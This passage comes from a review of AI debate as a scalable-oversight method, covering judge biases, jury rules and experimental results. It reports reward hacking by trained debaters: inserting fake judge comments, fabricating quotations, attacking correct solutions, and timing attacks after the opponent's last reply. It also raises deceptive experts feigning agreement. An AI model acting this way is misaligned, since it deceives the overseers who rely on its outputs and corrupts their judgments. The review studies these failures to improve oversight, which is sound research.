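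A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the trick. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the other side could not point out a false dilemma or ask what the jargon meant. The experiment shows that judges are susceptible to these tricks, but it did not test whether an opponent could have undone the effect, which is an opponent's main purpose.

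The 88 people who correctly named the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Pointing out tricks might help judges. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may have been more likely to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because the order never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser opened in two stories and the innocent suspect's accuser opened in the other two, so the second pair of mysteries could just have been harder. In previous work cited by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker had the advantage.

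Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other kinds of reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. Nobody in this experiment used one, and good judges may look for physical evidence without being told.

### Models that take sides

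Language models also show belief bias. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were. The models gave 6 or 7 out of 7 to bare assertions they agreed with, and 1 or 2 to well-made arguments for the opposite view, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. Ratings inflated by agreement accounted for 88% of the failures, and models showed the same bias when they judged debates.

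A model's leanings can also stay hidden until its role changes. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that people disagree on, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether one patient should undergo a paralysing procedure to save four others from paralysis. They tested five models in three roles. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it scored or compared two answers that took opposite sides, with ties allowed. As debaters, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy decided the outcome.

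The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but much more likely to take a side as judges or debaters. As judges, they also tended to keep their initial view, whoever was debating.

A judge can be right to take a side. If one of two short essays on live music is better argued, a judge asked to compare them should say so. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation, and that they gave both answers very low scores when the answers were a single word. But it is a mistake to treat "this essay was better" as "this answer is right". A developer who trained a model on verdicts read that way could teach it a firm position on a question that divides people, even though the judge would have called the question debatable if asked directly.

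The prompt's wording also affected the verdict. In early tests, GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option. If the goal is to report how the debaters' values differ rather than to pick a winner, the prompt should therefore list that as a permitted verdict.

### Adding more judges

If one judge may be biased, an obvious remedy is to use several. The *Condorcet jury theorem*, which Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022) set out in *Who Reviews The Reviewers*, supports this when judges are independent and more likely to be right than wrong. Adding judges then makes the majority more accurate. If each is more likely to be wrong, adding judges makes the majority worse:

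| Number of independent judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A jury removes random errors but can magnify systematic ones. If most people wrongly think that 91 is prime, a jury of 101 is almost certain to agree with them. Jurors also need to be independent. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so seven of their votes contain little more information than one.

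Carro and colleagues say that Voudouris, Witte and Akata reached a similar conclusion in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). That theoretical paper shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. It argues that diverse juries might reduce the problem, but that a jury will not help if its members share a bias.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the majority verdict of people who judged the same kind of debate was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Under this rule, one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 40% and 45% confident, so the method depends on confident people being right more often.

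Discussing the claims after the debate did not improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Discussion with two AI models didn't help significantly either.

The effect of discussion on AI judges' accuracy depended on the makeup of the panel. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true general belief and others a false one. Discussing a debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven judges with different personas, drawn at random from five models. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus made them significantly less accurate.

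Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. On the panels of seven copies, judges who started with a true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those who started with a false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. On the diverse panels, the first group abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and the second adopted it 27.8% of the time. Because the diverse panels mixed both models and personas, the experiment cannot show which kind of diversity helped.

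Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a panel of three language models on cases that a decision model called Jev had gotten confidently wrong. On 82 of the 83 cases that every judge answered, the panel's middle verdict repeated Jev's mistake. This agreement might mean that some of the official answers were wrong, but if they were right, the panel was almost useless for correcting Jev's confident mistakes.

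Unanimity among judges can be a warning sign. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan considers courts and committees that someone has forced to agree, and argues that the best defence is to treat a unanimous vote to convict as a sign of coercion and refuse to convict. A debater could also win every judge's vote with a trick that works on everybody or with an excellent argument, so a unanimous verdict is a reason to examine the debate more closely rather than to reverse the result.

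A jury can sometimes correct a mistaken majority if its members also predict how the others will vote. Suppose 60% of a jury believe that 91 is prime and expect 90% of the jury to agree. The other 40% know that 91 is 7 times 13, but they also know that the mistake is easy to make, so they expect 70% to say "prime". The average prediction is that 82% will say "prime", but only 60% do. "Not prime" is therefore more popular than the jury predicted, and a rule that picks the *surprisingly popular* answer picks the correct one. The rule needs some jurors who know the truth and also know that others don't, so it can't correct a jury that is uniformly mistaken.

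None of these rules specifies how much preventing a death is worth. If seven of twelve jurors value it above 3.33 million euros, Marta wins, but the vote shows only that most of those jurors held that view. The jury could instead publish all twelve figures, so the city could see how close the verdict was and how it would change with different jurors.

### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

On some questions, nearly every available judge may be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes many tasks without clear standards, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AI agents doing that research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work.

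Most of the proofs behind debate rely on the judge answering correctly. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allow for mistakes by a person. They depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and anyone using the method must supply upper limits for both.

Irving proposed another approach in the UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Suppose a judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. Alice can then win only if her argument would survive that many errors, whichever questions they affected.

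Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, and Bob may overrule one in a hundred of the judge's answers. If the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime, Bob can overrule that answer and win. But he can also beat an honest Alice who says 25, by overruling the judge on 89, which is prime. Her argument is fragile because a mistake about any one number changes the total.

The argument about 99 papers, 66 of which support a statistical assumption, is harder to overturn. If Bob may overrule 5% of the judge's answers about those papers, he can remove at most 4 from Alice's side, which leaves her with 62, still a majority. Irving's rule, like the prover-estimator protocol, rejects some true claims because the arguments for them are too fragile.

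The 5% in this example is a share of the 99 papers. If it were a share of all the questions people normally answer, Bob could overrule the judge on all 99, because they would be a tiny part of that total. Debaters might also steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet and usually get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions would not make the debate safe. Irving points out that researchers can always see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge. Researchers would still have to assume the judge answers enough of those correctly.

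Bob's list of exceptions would also be far too long to write out. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up, much as in cross-examination. Testing the copy on a sample of questions would show whether it objects too often. But the copy would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid that.

In the discussion under the proposal, a reader asked how to measure ε, the allowance for human error, when there is no answer key. One suggestion was to have teams with more expertise spend longer on some of the questions and compare their answers with the judge's. Another was to raise ε until the AI system stops making progress, then lower it a little. This second method would base ε on how much error the work can tolerate, whether or not judges are actually that reliable.

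## What experiments with AI debaters have found

The proofs behind debate describe ideal debaters, so they don't establish how often a real judge will reach the right answer. Researchers usually test this with questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They compare how accurate the judge is after a debate with how accurate it is after consultancy or without help.

### Debates about hidden information

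In Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment, the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The debaters couldn't explain anything, so the experiment showed only that competing debaters will pick out useful evidence.

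Most of the experiments that followed used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge either can't or has very little time to. In the earliest of these studies, people debated for one or two turns, which did not make judges significantly more accurate, according to Google DeepMind. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues removed the limit on debate length and let judges question the debaters. Debate then worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

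Models soon became better debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models write several versions of a speech and use the most persuasive one. Quanta Magazine reported that model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after these debates, compared with 54% without a debate. Human judges also made fewer mistakes than with consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate copies of itself. This made the judge more accurate, while training consultants to persuade did not.

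All these judges were missing the story, so a debater could help just by quoting the right sentence. But an overseer of advanced AI may have all the information and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge could see everything but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But when the judge had all the information, debate was not significantly better than having the judge answer alone.

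Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a consultant assigned a random answer often argues for a wrong one with no opponent to challenge it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) measured how much more an AI system gains by arguing for a true answer than for a false one. On that measure, consultancy did worse than having the judge decide without hearing any arguments.

### A critic for a weaker judge

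*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In its version of debate, a *proposer* solves a problem, and a *critic*, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with the solution and explains why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the matching consultancy setup, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This makes the comparison fairer, because neither model has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong.

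The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test where the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The researchers later added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

Judges were scored by *macro-F1* because a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. An F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge catches with the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the equivalent score for right solutions. On the puzzles, a judge who approved every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100.

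| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
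| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. Compared with a judge who saw only the solution and heard no speeches, debate did about 5 to 19 points better in four rows, and between 1 point better and 5 points worse in the other four. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse.

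On the code and puzzle tasks where debate helped, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The critic mainly helped judges avoid approving wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues found that success depended on the critic being better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on the judge checking what the critic said.

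An earlier version of their post gives an example of each outcome. One programming task was to build a tree with *n* nodes and a given total *s*. To get the total, you count the nodes in the branch that starts at each node, including the node itself, and add up the counts. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than *n*, so it relied on the hidden assumption that any total of at least *n* was possible. The judge approved the program after testing it on the examples provided. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3. The judge worked through that case, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

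In the other example, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge approved the program, wrongly claiming that it handled this case separately. When this judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

Even judges that did check relied heavily on the critic. For Qwen3.5-35B on the programming tasks, recall (the share of cases a judge labels correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may have occurred because the questions the critic got wrong were harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accepted the verdict of a better-informed critic without scrutinizing it.

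The results also depended on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code from 14.0 points to 7.3, though the gain remained significant. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had found no meaningful benefit from debate with weaker models.

One reader objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the set-up was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. That criticism is fair if the aim is to test whether debate can restrain a system that tries to mislead its judge. The experiment is better evidence about whether an independent review helps a weak judge, and such a review does seem to help if the reviewer is good enough.

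These debaters also wrote ordinary prose instead of following a protocol backed by proofs, such as prover-estimator debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this free-form approach.

### Training models to win

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and a critic that helps an untrained judge might become much less helpful once it learns what wins. In August 2026 Google DeepMind tested this on difficult mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, and Bob, the same model with different instructions, critiques it. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout, then judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

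The researchers compared this with training Alice alone in front of the same judge. They also trained a model with an answer key to estimate the best either method could achieve.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the weaker judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, with the weaker judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, with the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the answer key, but that was only 2.1 percentage points. It made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. When Alice trained alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

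Alice's most common trick was to add fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This would help developers who have no answer key, because they can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and they should stop training.

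Bob also learned to look for unsupported premises. One of his two main strategies was to point out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified. The other was to quibble about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training he often admitted that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did, because he was rewarded for beating Alice even though he was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

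Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Google DeepMind solved this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. The researchers acknowledge that the cap can leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake. A hidden assumption that takes several steps to reach would be hard to explain in so few words.

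When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and emphasised his claims in capital letters. Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable, though it had made no difference with the ordinary judge. So the value of later speeches may depend on how much help the judge needs.

In a separate experiment, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when his reward depended only on that. He improved slowly when he instead had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

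Wells and co-authors ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a less reassuring result. They trained a Qwen model on an easier set of mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained a mistake, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to say in the first that the solution looked correct and then attack it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply.

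The proposer could improve even as the judge got worse because a correct solution still gave it the best chance of approval. That might be good enough for a developer who wants only the solutions, but it is no use to someone who wants to learn from the debates which assumptions a solution depends on.

Google DeepMind thinks the difference between the two results comes partly from the problems used. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier ones, so Wells and co-authors limited how much it could reason before answering. Neither result shows what would happen with a much more capable debater, which might find weaknesses in the judge that a word limit doesn't address.

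### Experts who try to agree

If the desire to win causes these problems, one option is to remove it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts double crux for AI systems. Two expert models answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, they exchange arguments for up to five turns. In each turn, both look for the premise, step or smaller question that their disagreement depends on, reconsider their confidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The discussion stops when they agree, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

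The researchers used 620 difficult questions, mostly at graduate level, on which exactly one of the two experts started with the right answer. For comparison, the same experts also held debates in which each defended its original answer for all five turns. In a third arrangement, *double consultancy*, they argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
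|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| More accurate expert, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but judges did no better after a debate than if they had chosen between the two experts' answers at random. Choosing at random would have scored 50%, because one of the experts was always right at the start. Judges did better when the experts ignored each other, which suggests that the exchange confused the judges.

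Collaboration looks weaker when compared with the experts themselves. Always trusting the more accurate expert would have scored 64.6%, though a supervisor may not know which expert that is. With GPT-4o and Claude, collaboration also did worse than double consultancy.

The judge had little effect in the collaborative version. Each pair of experts reached agreement in at least 96% of discussions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judge models, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. With that judge, more than a third of the discussions must therefore have ended with both experts settling on a wrong answer, even though one of them had started with the right answer and would have kept arguing for it in a debate. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*.

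When the researchers tried stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude, debate did better by about 3 to 4 points. They suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict that weaker judges can't. They also assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably. A deceptive expert could pretend to be persuaded, or wait for an honest expert to give in, and no opponent would have a reason to expose it. So collaboration may be a good way to use trusted experts, but scalable oversight also has to work when the experts might be deceptive.

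### Right answers and exposed assumptions

Nearly all these experiments score the judge's final answer. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) notes that research on debate between language models in general also mostly evaluates the outcome and only occasionally the arguments. A judge can get the answer right without noticing what an argument took for granted, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether debate exposes hidden assumptions.

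In Google DeepMind's experiment, the scoring could discourage debaters from exposing hidden assumptions. The judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was right, so Bob was supposed to lose if it was, even if he had shown that her solution depended on an unjustified assumption. This could realistically happen. When Elasky and colleagues tried debates on olympiad mathematics, they found models reaching correct answers through steps that made no sense.

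Some studies come closer to testing whether debate exposes hidden assumptions to a judge. Ku and colleagues scored whether models chose the right missing premise, but the models picked from only two candidates and the study had no judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims that divide people, but it scored judges on facts that experts had checked. Radharapu and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer, but their results show the judge's leanings, not whether the judge understood how the two sides' values differed.

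In the collaborative experiment, the experts had to name the point their disagreement depended on, which could well be a hidden assumption. But Jiang and colleagues scored the final answers and how well the experts' confidence matched them, so an expert could name the wrong point and still get full marks.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could reveal a causal assumption hidden in a scientific proposal, or an overlooked factor that could explain an experiment's results, but they say their experiments don't test this. Google DeepMind warns that debate may work differently on tasks involving value judgments than on mathematics, because judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

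None of these studies measures whether judges know more about a claim's hidden assumptions after a debate than before it. Testing this would require arguments whose hidden assumptions someone has already identified. Researchers could write out a complete argument and delete a premise, or ask people what they relied on when they made an argument. Asking people is slower, but it can find the assumptions they used as well as those the argument needs. People with very different views should check the list of assumptions, or it will leave out whatever the researchers and debaters all take for granted.

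The judge would then have to say, before and after the debate, what the argument assumes and which of those assumptions are value judgments. The question should be open-ended, because a list of options would give the assumptions away. Suppose an argument has five known assumptions, and the judge names one of them before the debate. Afterwards the judge names six assumptions, including four of the known ones. The share found rises from 20% to 80%, but the other two answers may be spurious. Unless the score accounts for spurious answers, a debater could do well by reciting every assumption it can think of.

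Someone also has to decide whether the two extra assumptions are mistakes or real ones that the researchers missed. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), a collection of critiques rated for quality, could help to train or check the people or models who decide. It also gives a reason not to leave these decisions to models alone, since reasoning for longer before judging a critique didn't help them much.

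For value judgments, researchers could ask the judge to predict what the debaters would say about a different case. If the car ban prevented 15 deaths a year at the same cost, Marta would support it and Tom would oppose it. If it prevented 25, both would support it. A judge can work this out by understanding roughly how much they disagree about the worth of preventing a death, but not by remembering only that Marta won. Checking the predictions requires knowing the debaters' real values, which is easy with invented debaters like Marta and Tom and harder with real people.

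A fair test would also compare debate with methods that use fewer resources but might reveal just as much, such as giving the judge more time alone, asking one model to list the assumptions, or showing the judge a single critique. Elasky and colleagues' results make the single critique a serious alternative to debate. One message was enough to show that a program would fail on a tree with three nodes. But Tom needed several challenges, each depending on Marta's last answer, to find out what price she put on preventing a death. Later speeches could still reveal many hidden assumptions even if they don't make the verdict more accurate.
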